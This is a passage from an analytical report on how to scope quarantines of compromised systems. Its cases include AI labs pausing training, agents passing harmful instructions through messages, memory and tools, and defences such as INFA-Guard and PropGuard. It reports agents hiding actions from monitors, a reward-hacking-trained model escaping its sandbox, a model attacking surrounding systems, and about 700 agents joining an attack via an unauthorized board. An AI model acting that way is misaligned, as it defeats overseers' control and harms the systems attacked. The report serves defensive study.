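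Only the Fable 5 suspension ended with a decision by someone outside the company. In the other cases, the organization that was losing time and money also judged whether it was safe to continue. Outsiders have little means of checking that judgement, though it isn't necessarily wrong. Anthropic was planning an independent review of its incidents by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, but did not make the restart depend on the result.

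On 22 October, METR and the research group Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities at OpenAI from a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the groups had not verified the fixes.

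A condition is easier to check if it specifies a test. OpenAI used one in an earlier case involving a single internal model. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the company replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved and said the new controls caught far more of the unauthorized actions. Someone outside the company could repeat such a test. But the test covers only failures that have already happened, and "far more" does not show how many actions still got through.

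After the October restart, OpenAI kept one function switched off, which was live internet access for training its most advanced models. It now trains them using stored web pages instead, and will do so until its safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that OpenAI has not explained what would be enough.

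During the September pause, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases, like those in aviation, as a goal it has not reached.

By 18 November OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to employee use, and another before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that an internal advisory group may review these decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Neither body is independent of OpenAI, but the board committee is further from the researchers who want to continue. The company was also holding back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, until it met the safety standards.

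### Narrow and wide pauses

A narrow pause lets useful work continue, including work that makes the models safer. Stopping every evaluation also stops the tests that could reveal whether a model is dangerous. While Anthropic's outside evaluations were on hold, for example, the evaluators could not test its unreleased models.

A narrow pause also makes sense if related models behave differently. OpenAI tested this with difficult cybersecurity tasks in which the model could attack surrounding systems instead of solving the task. With its production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. If those results held in normal use, a pause aimed at Sol's behaviour could leave Astra running. But OpenAI designed the tests, and a model that behaves well in them may not behave well elsewhere.

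OpenAI had a separate reason to keep customers' services running. Based on tests it ran afterwards, it believes the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the July incident. If so, the danger was confined to research, where those safeguards were absent, and cutting off the public would have achieved little. The claim is plausible but comes only from OpenAI.

One argument for wider pauses is that the companies knew little about the problem beforehand. Anthropic acknowledged in September that its pre-release audits had not warned it of misalignment this severe. If a company missed the behaviour in one model, it can't be confident that the same audits would find it in a related one. Until it has a better test, pausing all the related models is safer, though it may prove unnecessary.

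An Anthropic experiment suggests how related models could share such behaviour. Researchers trained a model on 80 real environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In later simulations, it tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. Anthropic chose the 80 environments for their flaws, so ordinary training should have a weaker effect. Still, the result suggests that a model's training environments can matter more than its version number.

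If so, the useful device class may be every model trained on the same faulty environments, even if their names and release dates differ. A laboratory that records which models used which environments could pause those models and leave the others running. Without records, it would have to guess which related models to pause, or pause them all.

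## Networks of AI agents: how quickly and completely to isolate

A laboratory that pauses every model trained on the same faulty environments may still miss some compromised agents, because agents can pass harmful behaviour to one another while they work. For example, a company may have one agent plan a task, others search for information or write code, and another check the result. If a harmful instruction reaches the planner, it may soon reach the rest, even if they run on different models.

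An AI agent is infected if it follows a harmful instruction and can pass it on to other agents. To stop the spread, the operator has to isolate infected agents faster than they infect others. Most of the evidence comes from simulations and small experiments, not from attacks on working fleets.

### How an instruction passes between agents

A language model receives its instructions and its data as the same kind of text, so it may obey a sentence it should only have summarized. If a research agent reads a web page containing a harmful instruction and repeats it in a summary, the agent that reads the summary may obey the instruction and repeat it in turn. Jing and colleagues note that harmful content can also spread without a direct instruction, when agents debate a question and persuade each other of a false conclusion.

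An infection can persist in shared memory after the operator isolates the agent that started it. Hours later, other agents may still read an instruction that agent saved, so the operator has to clean or quarantine the memory too.

One agent can affect another through a shared tool, even if the two never exchange a message. An agent may obey text that a tool returns, and a tool's description can influence the agent before it uses the tool. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (Wang, 2026) describes two agents that share a date-formatting tool. The first agent's preferred format stays in the tool's settings, so the second receives dates in an unexpected format and its analysis goes wrong. An ordinary log shows only that the tool ran successfully. The error in this example is accidental, but a harmful setting could spread the same way.

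### The condition for containment

The system can be drawn as a graph in which each agent is a point. An arrow runs from one agent to another if the second reads something the first produces, whether through messages, shared memory or shared tools. The shape of the graph limits how far an infection can spread. In a chain, an infection that starts at the last agent cannot spread, while in a star the central agent can infect all the others.

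Suppose each infected agent infects three others an hour until the operator isolates it. If isolation takes 30 minutes on average, each agent infects 1.5 others, each of those infects another 1.5, and the outbreak grows. If it takes 10 minutes, each agent infects only 0.5 others and the outbreak dies out. In general:

R = infections per hour × mean time to isolation in hours

The outbreak shrinks if R, the average number of agents each compromised agent infects, is below 1. If each compromised agent infects three others an hour, the mean time to isolation must therefore be under 20 minutes.

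An operator should aim well below that limit. When R is below 1, an outbreak that starts with one agent infects an average of 1 + R + R² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − R) agents, including the first. Delaying isolation from 10 minutes to 18 raises that average from two agents to ten.

The mean time to isolation also has to include the agents that the operator misses at first. Suppose the operator isolates 90 percent of infected agents after 10 minutes but takes two hours to find the other 10 percent. Each infected agent then infects an average of 3 × (0.9 × 1/6 + 0.1 × 2) = 1.05 others, so the spread continues. The agents missed at first cause more than half of the new infections. The table shows three ways to bring the outbreak under control.

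| Change | Others infected by each agent | Average size of an outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.05 | Keeps growing while there are agents left to infect |
| Isolate the 90 percent after 5 minutes instead of 10 | 0.825 | 5.7 agents |
| Isolate 95 percent after 10 minutes instead of 90 percent | 0.775 | 4.4 agents |
| Find the missed agents after one hour instead of two | 0.75 | 4 agents |

If the operator never finds some of the infected agents, even isolating the others instantly will not stop the spread, because each missed agent keeps infecting others indefinitely.

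The calculation assumes a constant rate of infection, many uninfected agents and no reinfection. In a network of 20 agents, an infected agent soon runs out of others to infect, so the calculation overstates the spread. It understates the spread if a repaired agent reads the same poisoned memory and becomes infected again. The rate also differs between agents, and a central agent with 30 links may need to be isolated within seconds even if the average agent can safely be isolated later.

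Cutting links can contain an outbreak without isolating any agent. Suppose each infected agent infects an average of 0.7 others in its own region and 0.5 in another, so the reproduction number (R) is 1.2. If the operator blocks messages between the two regions, R falls to 0.7 and the outbreak dies out. Work inside each region can continue as long as it doesn't depend on the other region.

### What computer worms showed

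*Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) examines a similar problem with worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another. The paper simulates a worm like Code Red, which infected about 360,000 computers in 2001. In the simulation, each infected computer tries ten random internet addresses a second. There are about 4.3 billion possible addresses, so each infected computer would at first find about three vulnerable computers an hour (10 × 3,600 × 360,000 ÷ 4.3 billion).

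This is the same rate as in the example above, and the result is similar. A defence that blocked infected computers one by one had to react within 20 minutes to keep the worm from spreading widely. A defence that recognized the worm's code and blocked it in transit had about two hours, because it needed to identify the worm only once rather than find each newly infected computer.

The study concluded that a defence would have to cover nearly all the paths between vulnerable computers, since a worm keeps spreading along any left open. It also concluded that the response had to be automatic. By the formula above, a worm ten times as fast would leave only two minutes to block each computer.

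AI agents mostly communicate over links that their operator created and can cut, whereas Code Red tried addresses at random across the whole internet. But agents' messages are harder to filter. Code Red's copies were almost identical, so a filter could match a fixed pattern. An agent can reword an instruction each time it passes one on, so a filter has to recognize the meaning, which is slower and less reliable.

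Recovery differs too. Restarting a computer removed Code Red, although the worm could reinfect it until someone fixed the underlying flaw. An agent may remain compromised after a restart if it reloads the harmful instruction from its memory.

### Separating attackers from the agents they mislead

Two defences published in 2026 try to find infected agents from their conversations. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attackers, which an intruder controls from the start, from infected agents, which answer correctly at first and then adopt the attacker's answer. In one experiment, attackers acted for only one round of conversation. By the third round, the attack was more successful when the defence dealt only with attackers than when the defence also dealt with infected agents, by 11 percent for poisoned memory and 30 percent for harmful tool output.

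INFA-Guard uses a neural network to estimate how likely each agent is to be an attacker and how likely it is to be infected. The neural network compares the agent's latest reply with its earlier ones and with its neighbours' messages. An infection has to come from a neighbour, so if one agent looks infected while all its neighbours look healthy, INFA-Guard either dismisses the alarm or marks the most suspicious neighbour too.

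INFA-Guard replaces each suspected attacker with a copy of the agent it rates least likely to be an attacker. It leaves infected agents in place and uses another language model to rewrite their replies to remove the harmful content.

The tests used two models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B, in networks arranged as chains, trees, stars and random graphs. The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini in random networks after three rounds. An agent is faulty if it behaves maliciously or gives a wrong answer. A task succeeds if most agents answer correctly or, in the tool attack, resist the harmful instruction.

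| Attack | Faulty agents, no defence | Faulty agents, INFA-Guard | Successful tasks, no defence | Successful tasks, INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading arguments about common-sense questions | 59.3% | 23.3% | 41.7% | 76.7% |
| Misleading arguments about school mathematics | 18.0% | 6.7% | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Harmful tool output | 67.5% | 2.1% | 33.3% | 98.3% |
| Poisoned memory | 38.3% | 6.1% | 63.3% | 96.7% |

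On the common-sense questions, the share of faulty agents in undefended networks rose from 36 percent in the first round to 59.3 percent in the third. With INFA-Guard, it stayed at about 24 percent. Some of the faulty agents may have got a hard question wrong, so that 24 percent aren't necessarily infected.

INFA-Guard also worked in larger networks without retraining. Among 50 agents, the faulty share rose from 13.3 to 17.3 percent without a defence and fell from 10.2 to 9.2 percent with INFA-Guard. However, another defence, AgentSafe, did better when Qwen3-235B agents faced harmful tool output, leaving 0.3 percent of agents faulty compared with 3.7 percent for INFA-Guard.

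These figures can't be used in the containment condition, because the experiments count rounds of conversation rather than minutes. They also come from networks under attack, so they don't show how often INFA-Guard would replace healthy agents when there is no attacker. The detector needs to be trained on labelled examples of attacks, and it has to observe at least one round before it can act. That may be too late if an agent can do serious harm with its first action.

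### Tracing an infection to its source

*PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that reconstructs how an infection spread. It records every agent's state in every round, including the messages, memories and tool results the agent used. A scoring program picks the three most suspicious entries in this record, and a small language model then follows links from these to related entries.

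Next, another model judges which of these entries are harmful. PropGuard treats a harmful entry as a source if no earlier harmful entry led to it. It then repairs the source, for example by cleaning a memory or producing a new reply, and reruns the later steps that depended on it.

In one of the paper's examples, an attacker had poisoned some agents' memories, but the three most suspicious entries all belonged to honest agents that the attack had influenced. An operator who isolated only those agents would have left the sources running. PropGuard traced the influence back to every poisoned agent, though it also wrongly identified one harmless entry as a source.

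Yan and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4o-mini agents on the same four network shapes and similar attacks. They trained the tracing model only on random networks, but it also worked on the others. On common-sense questions, the share of faulty agents fell from 52 to 16 percent in chains and from 56.3 to 21 percent in stars. The share of successful tasks rose from 46.7 to 75 percent in chains and from 43.3 to 80 percent in stars.

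Yan and colleagues also retested INFA-Guard, which did much worse than in its own paper. Against harmful tool output in random networks, it left 17.7 percent of agents faulty, up from 2.1 percent in the original tests, while PropGuard left 7.3 percent. The two papers' undefended networks also differed, so the attacks were probably not equally strong. Timing may also have contributed, because Yan and colleagues applied the defences after three rounds, whereas INFA-Guard can normally act from the first. Each team found its own system better overall, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

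### Removing agents or repairing them

Removing an agent is simpler than repairing it, because the operator only needs to know which agent to cut off. But the other agents lose its work and any messages it relayed. Repair keeps the network intact but requires the operator to find and delete the harmful content.

Yan and colleagues compared the two by changing PropGuard to cut harmful parts out of the network instead of repairing them. In the table, the first figure in each pair is the percentage of faulty agents and the second is the percentage of successful tasks.

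| Attack | No defence | Removal | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading arguments | 45.3 / 55.0 | 22.7 / 76.7 | 18.3 / 83.3 |
| Harmful tool output | 48.3 / 51.7 | 10.3 / 86.7 | 7.3 / 96.7 |
| Poisoned memory | 45.7 / 53.3 | 11.3 / 85.0 | 7.7 / 93.3 |

Removing agents achieved 84 to 93 percent of the reduction in faulty agents that repairing them did. Repair mainly helped the network finish its work, raising the task success rate by 7 to 10 percentage points. This suggests removing agents first when an infection is spreading quickly and repairing them once it is under control.

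Removing suspect agents or steering them back to their task can do harm if the defence picks the wrong agents or interferes with sound ones. Zhou and colleagues tested AgentXposed, a rival system that can do either. With GPT-4o-mini on school mathematics, removal left 35.7 percent of agents faulty and steering left 26.7 percent, compared with 18 percent with no defence. Zhou and colleagues don't explain why.

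PropGuard can repair a discussion about an exam question by rerunning it, but outside the laboratory, agents may take actions that a rerun cannot undo, such as sending an email or flooding a street with a pump. An operator of such agents would have to delay these actions until a check is complete, or accept that repair protects only later work.

### Checks between agents

A third approach is to inspect each agent's output before the next one receives it. Wang tested this on four GPT-4o-mini agents working in sequence as a planner, an executor, a specialist and a validator. Wang introduced false facts, unwanted preferences or harmful instructions only at the planner, then measured how often each agent's output reflected them.

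Without checks, the planner's output was contaminated in 40 of 100 runs, the executor's in 47, the specialist's in 72 and the validator's in 75. At least one agent showed contamination in 78 runs. In 38 of those, the planner's output looked clean and the problem only became visible later. An operator who inspected only the planner, which received the harmful content, would have missed nearly half of the affected runs.

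Checks at every boundary in the chain of agents reduced contamination of the final output from 75 percent to zero, but at least one agent was still contaminated in 60 percent of runs. An operator would still have to repair the contaminated agents, especially if they could act on their own before the final output.

The figure of zero is a best case, because the checks compared outputs with reference answers produced before the contamination, which an operator would rarely have for new work. A check that instead looked for unusual behaviour and adjusted its own thresholds let contamination reach the final output in 4 percent of runs.

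Wang also found reasons to be careful about ending a quarantine. Asking a model to check its own output is unreliable. In a test with 20 runs per setting, self-checking raised contamination in Claude Sonnet 4 from 70 to 80 percent. When a separate, clean copy of the model did the checking, contamination fell by 20 to 79 percent across eight models, with a median of 36.5 percent.

A repaired agent may also pass a test just after the repair and then misbehave later. Wang tested three models with four types of contamination, running each combination five times. In three of the 12 combinations, the unwanted behaviour was absent at first but appeared in every trial 20 turns later. An operator should therefore test a repaired agent over a long conversation before reconnecting it.

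Much of this evidence comes from GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Stronger models may resist harmful instructions better, or pass them on more persuasively, so the percentages may not apply to newer agents.

### An epidemic account of AI agents

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, September 2026) applies epidemic theory to agents that go wrong without an outside attacker. In this account, one agent first departs from its instructions by accident, and some of the agents that read its plan adopt it. The departure spreads if agents adopt it faster than they correct themselves or operators isolate them. This is a more general form of the containment condition.

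A first departure can be unlikely for any one agent but likely across a fleet. If each decision has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a departure and the fleet makes 10,000 independent decisions a day, the daily chance of at least one departure is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63 percent. Making departures rarer leads to fewer outbreaks but doesn't reduce how far each one spreads.

Wu and colleagues measured adoption by giving agents records of another agent's unfinished, prohibited work and letting them resume it. The test had 20 scenarios on topics such as refunds, medical privacy and network security. The four models in the main test did harm in 0 to 5 percent of normal tasks but in 40 to 95 percent of tasks that began with such a record. One model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, obeyed 40 percent of direct harmful requests and continued 85 percent of the harmful work it inherited.

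This is evidence that an agent that has performed well on normal tasks may still be easy to infect. But the researchers used a modified model that rarely refused harmful requests to write the records, and ran each scenario only once in each condition. They did not observe an infection pass through several agents in succession. The next table separates the parts of the theory they measured from those they did not.

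| Part of the theory | What the study measured |
|---|---|
| How often an agent goes wrong by itself | Harm in 0–5% of normal tasks, too small a sample to estimate rare failures |
| How often an exposed agent joins in | Harm in 40–95% of tasks, using artificial records |
| Whether links exist between supposedly separate agents | Some do, in publicly available test software |
| How often agents use those links | Not measured |
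| How soon agents recover or operators isolate them | Not measured |
| Whether an outbreak would grow | Not measured |

The links matter because operators may not know about them. The study examined 14 ways of running public test software and found one standard setup in which two runs that were supposed to be separate could exchange data over a shared network. Turning off the receiving run's network blocked the exchange. Operators can look for such links by placing a harmless marker in one run and trying to read it from another.

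The study also included 60 tests in which the researchers cut short the record that one of the GLM models inherited. The model did harm in six of the 22 tests where the shortened record still ended with a complete proposed action, and in none of the other 38. Requiring fresh authorization for any action an agent inherits might therefore prevent some infections, though the researchers did not test this.

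OpenAI's July incident partly motivated this research. According to an investigation that Wu and colleagues cite, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board and about 700 took part in the attack. Nobody has established how the agents first found the board. The pattern looks like contagion, with agents learning of the board from one another, but similar models with similar tasks may have found it independently. Cutting the links between agents would help against contagion, but if the agents found the board independently, the operator would have to pause the whole device class, as OpenAI did with some of its work.

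### Robots that could infect their neighbours

Agents that communicate over the internet can infect each other across continents, but an infection exploiting a flaw found in 2025 could have spread only between nearby robots of one make. That September, IEEE Spectrum reported that two security researchers, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, had discovered the flaw in the Bluetooth connection of several four-legged and humanoid robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. Someone within radio range could take full control of a robot, and the researchers warned that it could then find and infect other Unitree robots nearby without human help.

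The flaw was in ordinary software, not in a learned model, and no outbreak is publicly known. Unitree said later that month that it had completed most of the fixes. Still, this case is closer to regional contagion than the insulin pump case is, because the researchers described how one device could infect the next.

Suppose a company has 40 vulnerable Unitree robots in one warehouse, 40 more in a warehouse in another city, and ten robots of a different make in each. An infection in the first warehouse would endanger the other 39 Unitree robots there, but not the ten of the other make or anything in the second city. The first quarantine should therefore cover a single cell, the Unitree robots in the first warehouse. The company would have to disable their Bluetooth, switch them off or move them apart, because the infection could still spread over Bluetooth if the company only disconnected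 the warehouse from the internet.

The network's links also change whenever a robot moves. If the company moves one robot back and forth between the two warehouses for demonstrations, that robot could carry the infection to the second city, even though no network diagram would show a connection.

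## Choosing the boundary

In the warehouse example, the right scope is a single cell because the researchers described how the infection would spread. Operators in most of the real cases had to choose a scope before they knew the route of spread, and some never chose one. The table compares the scopes they used with what the affected parts turned out to share.

| Case | What the affected parts shared | Scope used | What kept working | Was another scope feasible? |
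|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contec patient monitors, 2025 | Flawed firmware, under two brand names | Network connections of the whole class | Readings at the bedside | Narrower: no, because newer versions had a flaw too |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | An office network | The whole pipeline | Some local lines, by hand | Narrower: doubtful, because the pipeline relied on encrypted office computers |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | Possibly global business software | Production worldwide | Retailers, with disruption | Narrower: unknown |
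| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | Gateways with a password-only login open to the internet | None before the damage | Electricity generation | Yes: turning off remote login on all such gateways |
| Smaller Polish heat plant, 2025 | A private mobile network | None before the damage | Customers' heat and electricity | Yes: blocking traffic between devices |
| Viasat, 2022 | A management network | Individual modems | Customers outside one partition | Wider: necessary, but staff had only 73 minutes to find the source |
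| Lithuania's inverter law, 2024 | Makers' remote access from certain countries | Remote control of plants above 100 kilowatts | Generation | Wider: yes, but rooftop systems are harder to check |
| Baidu's robotaxis, 2026 | Possibly a cloud platform | Rides in Wuhan, and new permits nationwide | Other companies' existing services | Narrower: risky while the cause was unknown |
| Waymo on freeways, November 2026 | Driving software | Commercial freeway rides in every US market | City streets | Narrower: only if the cause was local |
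| CrowdStrike, 2024 | A sensor version and a rules file | The file, everywhere | Mac and Linux computers | Wider: no help to machines that had already crashed |
| LiteLLM, 2026 | Two versions of a library | Downloads of those versions | The official packaged image | Wider: necessary, to cover stolen credentials |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | One underlying model | Two products, for all customers | Anthropic's other models | Narrower: not by nationality, but later by blocking one technique |
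| OpenAI, September 2026 | Network controls for training | Tool use by its most capable models | Probably customers' access | Narrower: yes, but other runs relied on the same controls |

A narrow scope worked best when the operator could switch off only the dangerous function, such as a monitor's network connection or a robotaxi's access to freeways. An operator with several measures available still has to choose between them for each cell, and a short calculation can help.

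### The expected gain from one action

Let p be the probability that a cell is compromised, and H the harm a compromised cell would do if the operator left it alone. The expected harm of doing nothing is p × H. An action prevents a fraction e of that harm but causes collateral disruption that costs c, whether or not the cell was compromised. The expected loss after the action is therefore (1 − e) × p × H + c. Subtracting this from p × H leaves the expected gain:

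expected gain = e × p × H − c

The operator should choose the action with the largest gain, or do nothing if every gain is negative.

Suppose a water company has two device classes and divides the country into the north and everywhere else, which makes four cells. An intruder has taken over the class A controllers in the north. Class B supplies a hospital in each region. A compromised cell would do 100 units of harm. Cutting a cell's command link prevents 80 percent of that harm but causes 5 units itself. Stopping a cell prevents all of it but causes 20 units for class A and 50 for class B.

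| Cell | p | Gain from cutting the link | Gain from stopping | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A in the north | 1 | 75 | 80 | Stop |
| A elsewhere | 0.6 | 43 | 40 | Cut the link |
| B in the north | 0.3 | 19 | −20 | Cut the link |
| B elsewhere | 0.01 | −4.2 | −49 | Do nothing |

The resulting quarantine covers all of class A and the northern part of class B, at two different strengths. Limiting it to the north would have missed the rest of class A, and limiting it to class A would have left the northern hospital exposed.

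Cutting a link is better than doing nothing when p is above 0.0625. For class A, stopping is better than cutting the link when p is above 0.75. For class B, stopping is never better with these figures, even if the company is certain of a compromise, because it costs 45 more than cutting the link and prevents at most 20 more harm. The total harm would have to exceed 225 for stopping to be better.

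*Toward an Intent-Based and Ontology-Driven Autonomic Security Response* (2025) argues for the smallest response that defeats an attack, since it limits collateral damage and leaves the defender more options. This is good advice when the milder measure does defeat the attack, but in the example cutting the link leaves a fifth of the harm, so the company should stop the cell it knows is compromised. The choice for class A elsewhere is close. If cutting the link prevented only 70 percent of the harm, perhaps because malicious code was already on some controllers, the gain from cutting it would fall to 37 and stopping would be better.

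The costs are easy to underestimate. *STAIR* (2026) notes that isolating machines or restarting services can destroy evidence and disrupt legitimate work. It also cites UnitedHealth's figures for the 2024 attack on its subsidiary Change Healthcare: $2.2 billion in direct response costs and an estimated $867 million in business disruption. These figures cover only the company's own losses, so an operator who estimated c from such figures would leave out the harm to clinics and pharmacies that relied on the service.

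### How evidence moves the boundary

The probabilities in the example depend on how the intruder got in. Suppose investigators estimate a 65 percent chance that the intruder used a credential that every class A controller accepts, and a 35 percent chance of a local intrusion into the northern network.

| Cell | p with a shared credential | p with a local intrusion | Combined p |
|---|---|---|---|
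| A elsewhere | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| B in the north | 0.08 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

For class A elsewhere, the combined figure is 0.65 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.05, or about 0.6.

If investigators then confirm from the logs that the intruder used the shared credential, the company should stop class A everywhere, because stopping it outside the north now gains 70 and cutting the link gains 67. Cutting the link to class B in the north would be barely worthwhile, gaining 1.4. If investigators instead find an infected laptop on the northern network, the company should reconnect class A elsewhere, where the cut now loses 1, and keep the northern hospital's link closed, which gains 51. The quarantine would then mostly cover a region rather than a device class.

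Microsoft has built a similar inference into its security software. After an intruder takes control of a company's login service, a feature called predictive shielding restricts the credentials the intruder is likely to abuse next.

If the operator knows how often alerts of a given kind are right, that rate can also serve as a starting value for p. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) reports that customers at 208 organizations graded 1,088 alerts from an AI detector and found 80.1 percent correct overall, and 72.9 percent correct for alerts about an intruder's first entry. With the water company's threshold of 0.75, a typical alert about a class A cell would justify stopping the cell, while an alert about first entry would justify only cutting its link. However, customers may not grade a representative sample, and a detector tested on office computers may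 do worse on pump controllers.

### When costs don't add up

Choosing separately for each cell assumes that the loss from an action doesn't depend on what the operator does elsewhere. Shared dependencies can make this assumption false. Suppose class A pumps in the north fill the tank from which class B supplies the hospital. Stopping class A then also cuts off the hospital, so the loss is 70 instead of 20, and the gain falls from 80 to 30. Cutting the link has a gain of 75, so the company should do that instead, even though it knows these controllers are compromised.

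Stopping several cells together can also cause more disruption than the sum of stopping each one alone, because cells back each other up. If the credential was shared, stopping class A in both regions seems to gain 80 + 70 = 150. But if each region normally covers for the other, the disruption from stopping both might be 100 rather than 40, which would reduce the gain to 90. Stopping the north and cutting the link elsewhere would gain 147. Similarly, a power grid can lose only so much generation at once, so the last gigawatt an operator stops may cause far more disruption than the first.

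*ADAPTD* (2026), a model of automated defence against persistent intruders, addresses part of this problem by assigning a value to the connection between each pair of subnetworks. It has separate penalties for compromises, firewall changes and reinstalling systems that were never compromised.

Harm may not be additive either. If a compromised cell can infect others, H should include the damage it would do through them, which depends on how long it takes to isolate the cell.

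An operator whose cells share dependencies should compare plans that cover all the cells. Four cells with three choices each give 3⁴ = 81 plans, which a computer can check instantly. A company with 123 cells has too many combinations to check, but it can group the cells that share a dependency and compare plans within each group.

### Automated intrusion response

Staff may not have time for such calculations during a fast attack, so researchers have trained software to choose the response. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) tested such software on a network of 37 virtual machines. In each of 134 runs, an automated attacker spent two hours trying to take over machines. The defender could power off a machine or, for half the penalty, block its traffic to other parts of the network.

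The researchers used two versions of the attacker. The focused one ignored machines off the fastest path to a payroll server, and the exploratory one explored more of the network. Each table entry gives the average harm from the attack, the penalty for the defender's actions and the total, for runs in which simulated employees were also using the network. Lower numbers are better.

| Defender | Focused attacker | Exploratory attacker |
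|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,883 / 0 / 2,883 | 10,875 / 0 / 10,875 |
| Fixed rule that responds to every alert | 1,479 / 8,046 / 9,525 | 2,050 / 10,107 / 12,157 |
| Trained software | 1,435 / 11,770 / 13,205 | 1,815 / 12,456 / 14,270 |
| Software trained with some false alerts | 1,655 / 4,157 / 5,812 | 3,032 / 5,565 / 8,597 |
| Human operators | 2,141 / 815 / 2,956 | 1,806 / 1,069 / 2,875 |

Doing nothing beat every automated defender against the focused attacker, who captured few valuable machines. The automated defenders reduced the harm from the attack, but the disruption from shutting off healthy machines outweighed that benefit. If the focused attacker had done 3.4 times as much harm per captured machine, the best automated defender would have matched doing nothing. Against the exploratory attacker, the software trained with false alerts was already better than doing nothing.

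Much of the trouble came from false alerts set off by the simulated employees' ordinary work. The software responded by acting on machines nobody had attacked, which wasted time and reduced availability. The human operators were much better at ignoring false alerts, though only five people took part. The scores also depend on how an outside party rated the importance of each machine, and those ratings favoured keeping the network available.

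Even with a detector that is never wrong, responding to an attack can be worse than waiting for it to succeed and then resetting the system, according to *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (Kreidl, 2025). The model compares waiting with defending during the attack and with resetting at the first sign of one. Suppose that in each time step a quiet system has a 10 percent chance of coming under attack, an unopposed attack has a 20 percent chance of succeeding, and a defence has a 50 percent chance of stopping it. Each step under attack has a cost of 1, defending adds 10 per step, and a reset has a cost of 20 and always works. Kreidl's formulas then give an average cost per step of 1.56 for waiting, 1.76 for defending and 1.82 for resetting immediately.

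Waiting is better here only because a reset can repair the damage, which it couldn't do for a flooded street. The manuscript is also essentially unreviewed. A journal rejected the original version in 2010, and its reviewers thought the model was too simple to be very useful in practice.

Automated response did better on a small industrial system. In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) emulated a plant with two water tanks and three supervisory computers. Their software had access only to the volume of traffic between parts of the network. It received a penalty of 2 for resetting a computer, 3 for resetting a tank's control process, 12 for resetting everything, and 10 per time step for each corrupted tank. The researchers tested it against three kinds of attacker, with 20 runs of 100 steps for each. The best version performed nearly as well as a defender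 with access to the full state of the system.

That is encouraging for a water company, but the model treated resets as immediate and included no operational safety constraints. Le and Stadler plan to add such constraints in tests on an industrial system. They also had not studied how well the software works on other plants or against other attacks.

Carrying out a quarantine is easier than deciding on one. In *Implementation of Dynamic Microsegmentation for a Multi-Robot Network* (2026), researchers marked three robots as infected. The software moved them to a separate network segment and blocked their traffic, while the main controller and the healthy robots kept working. The test showed that the software could isolate the marked robots, but not that the system could recognize an infected robot.

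In hospitals, even correctly isolating a compromised device can interrupt treatment. *Clinical-Protocol-Aware Cyber Resilience for Connected Clinical Technologies Under AI-Enabled Adversarial Conditions* (2026) simulates a response team that can isolate up to five compromised devices per round and puts the clinically important ones first. It warns that good prioritization does not make immediate isolation clinically safe.

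### Containing a critical server selectively

A domain controller, the server that runs a company's Active Directory login service, is especially hard to quarantine. Isolating it can lock out the whole company, but an intruder who controls it can get into every account. Microsoft's *How cyberattackers exploit domain controllers using ransomware* (2025) says that intruders breach a domain controller in more than 78 percent of attacks directed by people, and that in more than 35 percent it is the main machine spreading the ransomware.

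*Automatic attack disruption* (AvivSharon, 2025) announces a feature that blocks only the network functions an attacker is misusing on such a server and leaves its essential functions running. The feature also covers the servers that translate machine names and hand out network addresses. In the expected-gain rule, it is meant to lower c without lowering e much. The announcement includes no test results.

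Microsoft describes one attack on a small or medium-sized manufacturer. Microsoft's software blocked one user's account early on, but the attacker obtained an administrator's account, entered the domain controller and created two new administrator accounts. When the attacker tried to run ransomware there, the software blocked the first administrator's account, one of the new accounts and the computer the attacker was using. The attacker then logged in with the other new account and began encrypting machines over the network. The software contained both that account and the domain controller, and Microsoft says the software stopped the encryption on every targeted device running it.

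The earlier quarantine was too narrow because it left out an account the intruder had created. Blocking every account created since the intrusion began would have covered that account, but might also have locked out a few new employees. The manufacturer's case shows that selective containment can work, but Microsoft, which sells the software, chose the example.

Microsoft also claims that its software disrupts ransomware attacks in three minutes on average and acts only when confidence exceeds 99.99 percent. The water company would be wrong to require that much confidence, since cutting a link in the example is worthwhile once confidence exceeds 6.25 percent. Microsoft has more reason to be cautious because it acts for many customers and doesn't know how much each interruption would harm them.

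For ordinary workstations, Microsoft uses full isolation and a lower threshold of 99 percent precision. A company whose software isolated 200 workstations a year at that precision would cut off about two healthy ones. In an attack on the direct-selling company QNET, isolation took 128 seconds from the first alert, with 102 seconds for the software to decide and 26 to act. The user had opened the malicious file before that alert, so the attacker had more than 128 seconds.

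In *Discover how automatic attack disruption protects critical assets while ensuring business continuity*, DorFenigshtein (2025) reports that giving more weight to weak signals on critical servers stopped attacks several days earlier in 40 percent of the incidents in which the system acted. In another 40 percent, it revealed attacks the system would previously have missed. The post doesn't give the number of incidents or explain how Microsoft counted them, so these percentages are hard to interpret.

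### False alarms

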